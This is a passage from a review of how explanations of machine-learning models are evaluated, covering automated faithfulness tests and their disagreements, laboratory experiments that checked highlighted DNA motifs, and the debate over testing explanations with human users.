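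AXE can reveal them only if they affect the predictions, because all it uses from the model is its outputs for real cases. In the earlier example of two X-ray networks that always agree, one detecting disease and the other posture, any explanation would get the same AXE score for both. Altered images could be used to tell the networks apart, but AXE excludes artificial inputs to resist fairwashing.

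### When the tests disagree

Running several tests may not settle which method to trust, because the tests often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Tomsett and colleagues that found only weak correlations between popular faithfulness scores. The method that did best on one score often did worst on another, and some scores depended heavily on settings their inventors had not documented. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that without ground truth, such scores usually show only roughly how a method compares with others.

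Tests can disagree even without measurement error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, which measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of many small changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's score for "bird" rises by 0.6 if a picture shows wings, a beak or both, and by another 0.3 if it shows a tail. A picture with all three scores 0.9.

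| Explanation | Fall after removing that part | Fall after keeping only that part |
|---|---:|---:|
| "The wings" | 0 | 0.3 |
| "The tail" | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The removal test favours the tail because the beak can replace the wings, while the mirror test favours the wings because on their own they account for more of the score. Both calculations are right about the network. The paper argues that "faithful" leaves open which inputs to compare, what response counts in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Testers have to make these choices based on the explanation's purpose. For example, US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. That requirement justifies some choices about how to test those reasons but leaves others open.

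A scientist might instead look for a result that several explanation methods agree on. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) warns that this agreement may be a fluke, and argues that each method must also be robust on its own, for instance by giving similar explanations for similar models. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are similar. Higgs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between input × gradient and two versions of LRP. The formulas for these methods are nearly equivalent for that kind of network, so if all three highlight the tropical Pacific, that is hardly better evidence than if only one does.

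### Judging rivals by one's own standard

Freiesleben and König make the more basic objection that, without a ground truth, researchers often define a desirable property, design a method to have it and then show that their method beats rivals designed for something else. They say such benchmarks become "advertisement space rather than an objective standard for comparison". Benchmarks have worked well for prediction because everyone can compare a forecast with the same outcome. For explanations, Freiesleben and König propose either evaluating more qualitatively or basing the benchmark on how well an explanation serves a stated purpose.

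The El Niño study by Hui and colleagues illustrates the problem. It defines four scores, then introduces a method designed to do well on all of them. The new method gets the best results on three, and the plain gradient wins the fourth by definition. Hui and colleagues motivate their scores with the model

f(x) = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

The output is 2, and integrated gradients gives each input a contribution of 1, which Hui and colleagues acknowledge is correct under the usual definition of a contribution. But they interpret an explanation as a direction in which to push the inputs. Raising both inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so integrated gradients fails by their standard. That standard has a stated purpose, to help scientists who want to influence an outcome, so it partly meets Freiesleben and König's demand. But this doesn't mean that their method explains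 El Niño forecasts better for every purpose.

Rawal and colleagues show mathematically that the choice of test can determine in advance which explanation method scores best. Many tests score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's response to artificial changes, and one can always define a method that minimises that error. LIME, SHAP or the gradient scores best depending on how the test generates the changes and measures the error. AXE has the same problem, because a method that searched for the inputs with the best AXE score would outperform other methods on AXE.

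A defender of these tests can reply that they can be useful without identifying the best method, because they can still reject bad ones, no matter who designed the tests. For example, Guided Backpropagation's failure on the scrambling test would count against it just as much if the inventor of a rival method had run the test.

This reply works under two conditions. First, the test has to detect explanations that are known to be bad. A researcher can check this by including random heatmaps, as Bommer and colleagues did. PGI and PGU did badly on such a check. Second, any correct answer to the user's question must have the property being tested. Stability fails this condition if the system is chaotic, and sparseness fails it if the network uses the whole map.

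## Checking an explanation by experiment on the phenomenon

Removal, scrambling and stability tests examine a network or its heatmaps. They do not show whether a highlighted stretch of DNA does anything in a living cell. Oh and Jin argue that such claims need evidence from outside the model, and the most direct way to get it is to change the DNA and observe the effect.

### Turning a heatmap into a prediction

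Suppose a network predicts a gene's activity from the DNA around it, and a heatmap highlights six letters. To make the claim that these letters matter falsifiable, a biologist could predict that changing them will at least halve the gene's activity, and that changing six other letters nearby will not. She needs the second edit because cutting the DNA anywhere might disturb the cell. If she suspects that the highlighted letters merely tend to occur beside the real cause, she can also edit their neighbours and leave the six letters alone.

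She can then give the network the same edited sequence. Comparing its response with the cell's helps to show where a mistake lies.

| Network's output after the edit | Gene's activity after the edit | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The explanation is right about both the network and the gene |
| Falls | Stays the same | The explanation is right about the network, but the network relies on something that is not a cause |
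| Stays the same | Falls | The explanation misreports the network, though the letters do affect the gene |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The explanation is wrong about both |

The COVID-19 networks belong in the second row because swapping the left-right markers on the X-rays changed the networks' output but not whether a patient was ill. The table holds only if the edit had no side effects and no other sequence compensated for the missing letters.

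Checking the network's response is the easier part of testing an explanation. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) does this for a network that assigns a risk score to patches of a tissue slide. If an explanation claims that fat cells among tumour cells raise the score, researchers shift the patch slightly to include some fat cells and look for cases where the score does not rise. Because the patch always shows real tissue, this method avoids the strange inputs that removal tests create. But moving the patch does not change the patient's tissue, so the experiment cannot show that fat cells make the disease worse.

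### DNA that is hard to copy

Gimpel, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation in the laboratory in *Predicting sequence-specific amplification efficiency in multi-template PCR with deep learning*. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies DNA in repeated cycles, and laboratories often use it on thousands of different sequences at once. Each sequence has the same short stretches, called adapters, at its ends, where a *primer* attaches to start the copying. Small differences in efficiency compound with each cycle, so a sequence that copies 5% less efficiently than average will be only about half as common as it should be after 12 cycles (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

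The researchers made 12,000 sequences of random letters, copied them for 90 cycles and measured how common each one was every 15 cycles. About 2% were copied very poorly. The proportion of the letters G and C is one known cause of uneven copying, but a similar share were copied very poorly in a second pool where every sequence had exactly 50% G and C. A network trained to identify the poorly copied sequences from their letters scored 0.88, where guessing would score 0.5.

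Their explanation method, CluMo, scores each letter's importance and groups the high-scoring stretches into recurring patterns, or *motifs*. Most of the motifs contained the letters CGTG, and in strands that copied poorly, they were usually next to the adapter at the start. Gimpel and colleagues noticed that these motifs could pair with part of the adapter. A strand could then fold back on itself into a hairpin, which would keep the primer from attaching and let the strand start copying from its own end.

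To test the motifs, the researchers inserted each of ten motifs at five different positions in 40 random sequences, producing 2,000 altered sequences. An outside laboratory copied these along with the originals. The most harmful insertion, TCGTGT directly after the first adapter, reduced efficiency by 4.8% on average, enough to halve a sequence's relative abundance about every 14 cycles. The motifs containing CGTG did the most harm at or near the ends. The comparison between positions matters because every insertion overwrites some letters, and overwriting them in the middle did less damage.

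Inserting a motif can show that the motif slows copying, but not that hairpins are the reason. The researchers therefore added four letters to each primer, which should stop a folded strand from copying itself. One poor copier that contained a motif recovered, its efficiency rising from 68% to 81%. The other poor copier they tested did not recover, so hairpins may not explain every case.

They also tried a sequence with entirely different adapters, which copied with 94% efficiency. Inserting six letters chosen to pair with one of the new adapters lowered efficiency to about 79%, and pairing with the other adapter lowered it to 81%. This is the most convincing of their tests because it distinguishes the hairpin hypothesis from the simpler idea that CGTG is bad for copying. The researchers had also derived the prediction from the mechanism rather than reading it off a heatmap.

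| Test | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Give the network new random sequences copied in another laboratory | Its score was about 0.8 | The network predicts well |
| Blank out the motifs in the network's input | Its score fell towards that of a simple model using only the mix of letters | The explanation is right about the network |
| Insert the motifs into real DNA | Copying became less efficient | The motifs cause poor copying |
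| Change the primers or the adapters | Efficiency mostly changed as the hairpin hypothesis predicted | Hairpins are the mechanism |

One prediction failed clearly when the researchers also trained a network on older data from Erlich and colleagues, who had used a different copying enzyme and different adapters. They tested it on the new pool, using the older study's enzyme and temperature but different adapters, and it scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. CluMo had linked poor copying in the older data to stretches rich in A and T, and that pattern evidently did not carry over to the new adapters. The CGTG motifs still slowed copying somewhat under these conditions.

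### Editing two letters of a genome

Because the letters in the first pool were random, a motif could hardly be a proxy for some other feature of natural DNA. The insertions therefore mainly checked that CluMo had picked out the right patterns. In a real genome, however, evolution has placed many sequences side by side, and a network may learn one that only accompanies the real cause.

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) describes BPNet, a network that reads 1,000 letters of DNA from the mouse stem cell genome and predicts where four proteins will bind. Two of the proteins, Sox2 and Nanog, each have their own motifs.

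To find out how the motifs interact, Avsec and colleagues experimented on the network. They put a Nanog motif into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted peak in Nanog binding, h(N). Then they added a Sox2 motif at a distance d and recorded the new height, h(N, S, d). The effect of the Sox2 motif is

h(N, S, d) / h(N),

and a ratio above 1 means that it helps Nanog to bind. Sox2 motifs increased the predicted binding of Nanog, most strongly within 35 letters, but Nanog motifs did not increase the predicted binding of Sox2. This one-way effect is a good hypothesis to test, because finding two motifs together in a genome does not show which of them helps the other.

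The researchers chose a region that contained both motifs and used CRISPR gene editing to change two letters in one motif or the other. They made three separate cell lines with each edit and compared them with unedited cells. Binding at known sites elsewhere in the genome looked the same in edited and unedited cells, so the edits had not disturbed binding in general.

Editing the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from that spot, removed almost all the Nanog nearby and reduced binding at the Nanog motif. Editing the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding there and in the surrounding DNA but had no noticeable effect on Sox2. These results matched the network's predictions for the two edited sequences and confirmed the causal claim that this Sox2 motif helps Nanog to bind. The explanation was unlikely to misdescribe the network, since it only summarised how the network responded to altered DNA.

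However, a single region cannot show how often the rule holds. Avsec and colleagues also found that Nanog motifs tend to lie a multiple of about 10.5 letters apart, the length of one turn of the DNA helix. Their evidence is the spacing of motifs in the genome and the binding measurements they used to train the network; they did not move any motifs to test the pattern. To explain the spacing, they suggest that Nanog may touch neighbouring proteins on the same side of the helix, or may prefer the exposed side of DNA wrapped around other proteins.

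### A drug can work for another reason

Gimpel and colleagues also used their network to predict which sequences would copy poorly, and left those out. Recovering 99% of the remaining sequences then took only a quarter as much sequencing. This method depended only on the network's predictions, so it would have worked just as well if the hairpin hypothesis had been false.

The same distinction applies to new drugs. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes how Stokes and colleagues used a neural network to find halicin, an antibiotic with little structural resemblance to known ones. The network's output did not include an explanation of how halicin worked, so the discovery confirmed only a prediction. Wong and colleagues later added an explanation method that searches each molecule for the part responsible for a high score. This led them to a new structural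 class of antibiotics, which worked against drug-resistant bacteria in infected mice.

The review treats the change as a sign that the field is maturing. The explanations may well have made the search more efficient, but a cured mouse does not show that the highlighted part of the molecule killed the bacteria. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that chemists test 20 molecules containing a highlighted part and 8 of them work. They then test 20 molecules that the network rated just as highly but that lack the part, and 7 of those work. The network would be good at choosing molecules, but the explanation would have added almost nothing.

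A better test would compare pairs of molecules that are identical except for the highlighted part. If removing that part made the drug useless, the chemists would know the drug needs it. They still would not know whether the part attacks the bacterium or merely helps the molecule get inside.

### When the experiment disagrees

A failed prediction can be hard to interpret. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* used AlphaGenome, a large model of the genome, to predict the effect of removing a motif. It compared the predictions with measurements from cancer cells that lacked CEBPB, a protein that binds to such motifs. Around one gene, TSC22D3, the predictions did not fully match the measurements.

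The model may be wrong about that gene. But motifs often work in groups, so deleting one at a time can misrepresent what it does alongside the others. According to the paper, the predictions and measurements also came from conditions that did not fully match. The interventions differed too, because removing a protein from a cell affects every site where it binds, while the simulated deletion affects only one. Deleting the same motif in real cells would be a fairer test.

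In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) looked for failures systematically. They applied five explanation methods to three models that predict whether a protein binds to a DNA sequence, then checked whether the highest-scoring stretch of the sequence overlapped the binding site recorded in a database of experimental results. For one of the models, the median overlap for the protein CTCF was above 0.5 with every method, where 1 is a perfect match. For MAX, which they had chosen as an easy case, it was only 0.2 to 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences had almost no overlap.

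These failures could come from the explanations or from the models. For SP1 and TBP, masking the highest-ranked letters hardly changed the model's predictions, which suggests that the explanations did not capture what the model was using. SP1 tends to bind where G and C are common, and TBP where A and T are. A model could predict their binding fairly well from the overall mix of letters, which no short highlighted stretch can represent. Even so, the researchers could easily find an individual sequence where the highlighted letters matched the binding site perfectly.

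### Where nobody can intervene

Climate scientists cannot alter the Indian Ocean, so they experiment on simulations built from physical equations. *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding* (2024) describes how they estimate the human contribution to an extreme event by simulating the climate with and without human emissions and comparing how often the event occurs. If a heatwave has a 10% chance of happening each year in the simulations with emissions and a 2% chance in those without, emissions have made it five times as likely.

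Scientists could test the dark Indian Ocean in Provenzano and colleagues' heatmaps in a similar way. They would run many simulations that differed only in Indian Ocean temperature, and others with an equally large warm patch somewhere else. If the winter oscillation hardly responded to the Indian Ocean, that would support the heatmaps, unless the simulations missed the link, as they often do in early winter.

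The simulation also has to be independent of the network. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Trok and colleagues, who trained networks on climate simulations and used them to estimate how a real extreme event would have unfolded in a cooler or warmer world with the same weather pattern. Rerunning those simulations could show only whether an explanation of such a network matches the simulated climate, which may differ from the real one.

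In a *natural experiment*, nature changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the rest of the system. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo blocked sunlight and cooled the planet for about two years, regardless of what the oceans were doing at the time. It therefore tests any explanation that implies how the climate responds to less sunlight. However, an El Niño developed at about the same time, and scientists cannot repeat the eruption without one to separate their effects.

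An independent dataset is usually easier to find. New records from the same ocean can expose a pattern that arose by chance, but a hidden cause that misled the network in the old records may also be present in the new ones. Data from somebody else's intervention are better. Avsec and colleagues used measurements from an earlier experiment that removed Oct4 or Sox2 from stem cells and recorded which stretches of DNA became less accessible. The motifs that BPNet ranked highest matched those stretches better than motifs found by two older methods.

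Established theory can also supply predictions to check. Before testing the mechanism in the laboratory, Gimpel and colleagues calculated that the hairpins would melt at 45 to 53 °C. The primers attach at 54 °C, so the hairpins were just stable enough to compete with them. The calculation also showed that a motif further from the adapter would form a weaker hairpin, which matched the positions CluMo had found. Similarly, if a warm Indian Ocean affects Europe's winter through the atmosphere, the disturbance must pass through the regions in between, and scientists can check whether it appears there in the right order.

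### Choosing which explanations to test

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that applied explanation methods, and found that only 2.81%, or about 100, tested the explanations in a laboratory. Nearly half relied on visual inspection of the explanations. Laboratory tests are rare partly because few studies can afford to test more than a handful of explanations.

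Somebody therefore has to choose, and expert judgement is useful here. CluMo produced a list of motifs and their positions, but people who knew about adapters and primers had to suggest hairpins and think of an experiment that could rule them out. A poor choice at this stage wastes money but doesn't by itself make a false explanation look true.

Experts may test only the explanations they already find convincing. Even if most of these succeed, the results don't show how the method does on the others, and correct but unfamiliar explanations may never be tested. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend choosing targets at random from across the whole range of importance scores, registering them before the experiment and reporting every result. They also recommend testing DNA that is known to be functional but that the method scored as unimportant, which can reveal what the method misses.

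A laboratory could spend part of its budget testing the hypotheses its experts find most promising and the rest testing a random sample. Only the random sample can show how often the method is right, and a small one leaves a lot of doubt. If 20 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 passes without a failure.

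To save money, Zhou and colleagues suggest running computational tests first, and stopping if several explanation methods strongly disagree or do little better than chance. Stopping when the methods do little better than chance is sensible, but stopping when they disagree could discard good hypotheses, since methods sometimes disagree only because they are designed to answer different questions.

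## Whether testing explanations with people is worth doing

When Gimpel and colleagues inserted the highlighted motifs into real DNA, the result did not depend on whether anyone found the explanation easy to read. Some researchers prefer to test explanation methods without people because they want to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Others want to know whether it helps anyone, and consider a method unproven until people have used it. Both groups say they are measuring the quality of explanations, so they seem to disagree more than they do.

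### Experts, lay people or nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide tests of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Example | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real work, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help | The researcher has a particular use in mind |
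| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | People predict the model's output from an input and its explanation | Experts are hard to recruit, or the question is a general one, such as which explanations people grasp quickly |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program measures how few inputs an explanation uses | People have already shown that they can use this kind of explanation, the method is immature, or an experiment on people would be unethical |

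At the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people wrote for the same task. At the second, participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would change the output. Choosing the better explanation measures only preference, but the other two tasks have right answers, which anyone can get by running the model.

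The third level relies on the other two. Sparseness, for example, is a reasonable stand-in for ease of understanding only if someone has shown that people understand sparse explanations better. However, a removal test used to measure faithfulness doesn't need this support, because faithfulness concerns the network and not its users. Much of the dispute comes from researchers using automated tests to measure both ease of understanding and faithfulness without saying which they are measuring.

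### The case for leaving people out

Nauta and colleagues collect the main objections to user studies. Petsiuk and colleagues think excluding people makes an evaluation "more fair and true to the classifier's own view". Herman and Ancona argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that reflect the network more closely. Suppose a network bases its forecasts on forty scattered patches of ocean. One heatmap shows all forty, and another blurs them into a single bright area over the tropical Pacific. Many people would probably prefer the second, although it is less faithful.

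Participants may also blame an explanation for the model's faults. For instance, if a model identifies a cat from the sofa it is sitting on, they may reject a heatmap that accurately highlights the sofa.

The other objections are practical. User studies take time and money, and their results are rarely replicable or even comparable. Many rely on online platforms that critics describe as largely unregulated and low-paying. Greenberg and Buxton, writing about software design, warn that testing with users too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. Miller and colleagues accept automated tests at this early stage but want more intensive human evaluation before a method is used in the real world.

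Several of these objections apply to some user studies much more than others. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and scored them on how well they could predict a model's output, whether or not that output was right. One of the models distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was grass or snow. Participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some also saw heatmaps while studying. The measure of usefulness was

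utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them,

averaged over the three rounds. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. They did well by learning the model's bad rule, so the experiment did not penalise an explanation for revealing a flaw in the model.

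Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the tests because an explanation can give the answer away. If a method always highlighted the left of the picture for "husky" and the right for "wolf", people who could see its heatmaps would predict the model's answers perfectly without learning anything about how it worked. A control group studied heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention. On the husky and wolf pictures, that group's utility was 0.95, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM.

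Testing each method on each task cost about $50, and participants earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so other researchers can test a new method later and compare it with the old results. The practical objections are therefore weak for experiments with lay people, but still serious for experiments with radiologists or climate scientists.

The bias towards simplicity is harder to remove. In a prediction task, an explanation gains nothing from being familiar, but it still scores lower if it is too complicated to learn from. Colin and colleagues accept this penalty because they think the most useful explanations are a compromise between completeness and ease of understanding. Because of this penalty, nobody should use their utility score to rank methods by faithfulness. They also found that no automated faithfulness score predicted when a method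 would be useful. On photographs that an accurate network often misclassified, all six methods had utilities between 0.90 and 1.00, so none helped.

### Explanations for finding faults

*Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) objects to treating a user study as the "ultimate validation" of an explanation method. It distinguishes two kinds of explanation research. "Blue" research produces explanations for customers and patients, which need to be simple. "Red" research helps developers and scientists find a model's faults or learn from it, and its explanations need to be faithful but can be complicated. The paper argues that red research gets too little attention, and that reviewers make it hard to publish by asking for user studies with a wide range of users.

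Biecek and Samek include scientific discovery in red research. They mention the search for antibiotics by Wong and colleagues and a study of AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. Examining AlphaZero's internal workings helped researchers test ideas about the game, such as how players could respond to different openings.

Biecek and Samek are right that testing an explanation on the wrong people can mislead. Inexperienced medical students may struggle with a heatmap that an expert radiologist would find very helpful. But Biecek and Samek also say that a method is good if it brings a measurable benefit to its intended users. Measuring the benefit to developers requires a user study that compares how well they find faults when they have the explanation and when they don't.

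Testing explanations with people is still necessary when those people have technical knowledge. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe research by Kaur and colleagues on data scientists who used SHAP and other popular explanation tools. Merely having explanations could make the data scientists too confident that a model was ready for use. An automated faithfulness test would not have revealed this problem, because accurate explanations could have had the same effect.

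### The case for including people

Liao and Varshney argue that how well an explanation works depends on its recipient, including what she already knows and why she wants it. A doctor may want an overview of a system when she first uses it and later want details about one patient. In earlier work, Liao and other colleagues interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems. Some were about the training data or how often the system was wrong, and even a faithful heatmap cannot answer those questions.

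People can also react to explanations in ways that researchers don't expect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers expected that showing people how a simple model used each feature would help them notice its mistakes, but it made them worse at noticing them.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender cannot claim success until someone has received and understood it. They call human testing the "gold standard" for claims of explainability, and point out that a drug company would not sell a drug it had tested only in simulations and mice.

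The drug analogy works well for the claim that an explanation helps people. But a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and a user study can likewise show that an explanation helps without showing how. Suh and colleagues think broad tests with people are probably unnecessary when scientists use explanations to discover how something works, because experts can check the resulting principles directly. That is true when the model has rediscovered a principle scientists already know, but experts may need an experiment to check a new one.

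### How many papers test with people

Estimates of how often researchers test explanations with people vary enormously. Suh and colleagues also report two smaller surveys, which the table includes.

| Who counted | Papers | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---:|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 0% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 whose titles or abstracts mention explainable AI or similar terms | 0.7% |
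| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method at twelve major conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on explaining systems that learn by trial and error | 32% |

Suh and colleagues found the 18,254 papers by searching Scopus, a large database of research papers, with a librarian's help. They then kept only those whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", which left 253. Three people assessed each paper and found that 128 included a human evaluation, 109 did not and 16 were off topic.

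The 0.7% is therefore 128 divided by 18,254, but it is best understood as a minimum, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers for human evaluations. The second search did not include the word "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" or "40 participants". If one in 20 of the unchecked papers had tested with people, the true share would be 5.6%. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search may be imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

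Nauta and colleagues instead reviewed the main text of every paper in their sample, so they could find user studies that the abstract did not mention. They also counted only papers that introduced a method, whereas the Scopus search could include papers that merely applied one. Their 22% is better evidence about new methods at leading conferences, but it may not hold for the rest of the literature. Only 23% of those user studies involved domain experts, or about 5% of all 312 papers.

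Neither count measures the quality of the tests. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many of the studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. Such ratings are often a poor guide to whether an explanation helps, so the share of papers with useful human evidence must be lower than either count suggests.

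### Moving the heatmap

If more faithful explanations always helped people more, automated tests could largely replace user studies. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with 200 university graduates recruited online. Participants saw wiggly lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line was a random sequence of 200 points, to which the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The random part had peaks and valleys of its own, so people could not easily tell which one mattered.

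A heatmap showed where to look. For one group, it covered exactly the right stretch of the line. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch, without changing its general appearance. Participants guessed the AI's answer for 20 lines and saw after each guess whether they were right. They then guessed its answer for 20 more lines without feedback, still seeing the heatmaps. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

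| Overlap of the heatmap with the right stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. But it fell only 1.9 percentage points from 70% to 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more between those two levels. They could not tell whether accuracy was lower at 85% than at 100%, because it could plausibly have been anywhere from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This suggests that understanding drops sharply somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap instead of falling steadily, though the experiment cannot show where.

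People who saw fully correct heatmaps were split in a way the averages don't show. Of the 51 in that group, 23 were right at least 80% of the time, while many of the others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody was right more than 75% of the time. Of the 23 who did well, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as a general trend in the line, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or been unable to put the pattern into words.

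People who prefer automated tests can point out that faithfulness mattered a great deal. At 70% overlap, the heatmap was only nine points out of place on a line of 200, yet people did little better than chance. They also didn't seem to realise how little they had learned, since 40% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps. A researcher who relied on such ratings could have missed most of the effect of the misplaced heatmaps.

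People who prefer user studies can reply that perfect faithfulness was not enough, because more than half of the participants given fully correct heatmaps were right less than 80% of the time. Raising heatmap correctness from 55% to 70% would look like progress on an automated test, but it made no meaningful difference to participants. Baer and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume higher correctness scores lead to better understanding.

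The experiment has limits that matter to both sides. It used no real AI, and shifting a heatmap sideways is only one way for an explanation to be wrong. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the badly placed ones did harm or just didn't help. Liao and Varshney also warn that how well people predict a model's output can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them make real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues found this in a study that used photographs of meals.

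A researcher without ground truth could still run this kind of test, because she only needs to know the model's outputs. If people predict those outputs well after studying one method's explanations and badly after studying another's, they probably learned more from the first. A bad result would be harder to interpret, because the explanation could be wrong or it could be correct but hard to use, as fully correct heatmaps were for many of these participants.

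### Checking faithfulness first

One compromise is to use both kinds of test. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research. Participants recommended checking that an explanation is faithful and stable before asking people to evaluate it. They also recommended measuring both how well users think they understand a system and how well they actually do, because a gap between the two could lead people to rely on the system too much or too little.

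Which measures matter depends on what the explanation is for. According to Stumpf and colleagues, an auditor needs explanations that she can understand, that are faithful and stable, and that cover as many cases as possible. How well people perform with the system's help is not relevant to her. For someone trying to improve a model, the main question is whether it gets better, and users' satisfaction matters less.

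The seminar's participants sketched an experiment for this second purpose. Two groups of medical experts, one with explanations and one without, would correct a model that sorts images of tumours into five types. Each expert would see 20 images, three of them misclassified. The researchers would then retrain the model on each group's corrections and compare the results. This design meets Biecek and Samek's demand for a measurable benefit and doesn't depend on whether the experts like the explanations.

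It makes sense to test faithfulness before running a user study, because studying a misleading explanation wastes people's time. But automated tests often disagree, and a faithful explanation of a chaotic system can fail a stability test, so requiring every explanation to pass first could rule out a good one. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate before deciding whether to go ahead with the user study.

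Haufe and colleagues consider human judgement important but insufficient as the only validation. They would involve people even earlier, to establish what users need to know. They quote an example from the inventors of LIME, in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses this to decide whether to trust the prediction. Haufe and colleagues object that an explanation may also highlight a suppressor variable, which the doctor will not expect to see. If doctors in a user study then made worse decisions, researchers would know that the explanation did not help them, but not whether the explanation, the model or the doctors' interpretation was at fault.

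### Judging an AI by its explanations

In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues propose using the quality of an AI system's explanations to measure the system's performance. This could be useful where nobody knows the right answers, as in scientific research or predicting whether a clinical trial will succeed. They compare it to how reviewers assess a scientific paper or a legal case by its evidence and reasoning. Their measures of quality include whether an explanation's premises are true, whether its conclusion follows, and whether it is clear and persuasive.

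They tried this on one example, a trial comparing an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia with a standard treatment. Older language models wrote explanations of why the new drug was more effective. Some were meant to be sound but unclear, and others clear but unsound. Different models then scored the explanations from 1 to 5, generally giving the sound ones 4 for soundness and the unsound ones 1. But when one model judged the unsound ones from a lay reader's point of view, its score for soundness rose from 1 to 3, and for persuasiveness from 1 to 4.

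This shows that language models could recognise some deliberate flaws in an argument. It does not show that systems with better explanations give more accurate answers, because Groth and colleagues did not compare the scores with any system's accuracy. In the medical imaging results from Jin's group, plausibility did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, which is a reason to doubt that the proposal would work with scores for persuasiveness.

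Testing explanations with people is more promising where someone can check parts of an explanation separately. If a system predicts that a trial will fail because the drug's target has no genetic link to the disease, a reviewer can look up the genetic evidence without knowing how the trial will end. A false premise would be a good reason to doubt the prediction. Even if the premises are true, the explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended such explanations, which show why a conclusion is valid but not necessarily what the model did. They can help people check an answer, but a scientist cannot use them to learn what pattern the model found in the data.

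### What the two sides still disagree about

Separating faithfulness from usefulness resolves the most general form of the dispute, because the two sides can then both be right. Petsiuk and colleagues want to measure whether an explanation reflects the classifier, and people's opinions are poor evidence of that. Suh and colleagues want evidence that people can understand a system, and removal tests cannot provide it. The objection that user studies favour simple explanations is also much less serious when a study measures usefulness, because an explanation too complicated for its users is less useful to them.

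Researchers still disagree about whether a faithful account that nobody can understand counts as an explanation. Nauta and colleagues say it doesn't, because their definition requires terms that people can understand. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects which papers get published. A reviewer who agrees with Nauta and colleagues can reasonably ask for evidence from tests with people when a researcher claims to have made a model explainable. The researcher could avoid this demand by claiming only that her method measures what the network responds to.

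Researchers also have to decide how to divide a limited budget, with little evidence to guide them. Baer and colleagues found that correctness could matter a great deal to people, while Colin and colleagues found that automated faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness. These results are compatible if the scores measure correctness badly, if the methods differed too little in correctness, or if other differences between the heatmaps mattered more. Until someone finds out which of these is true, a good score on an automated test is weak evidence that an explanation will help anyone.

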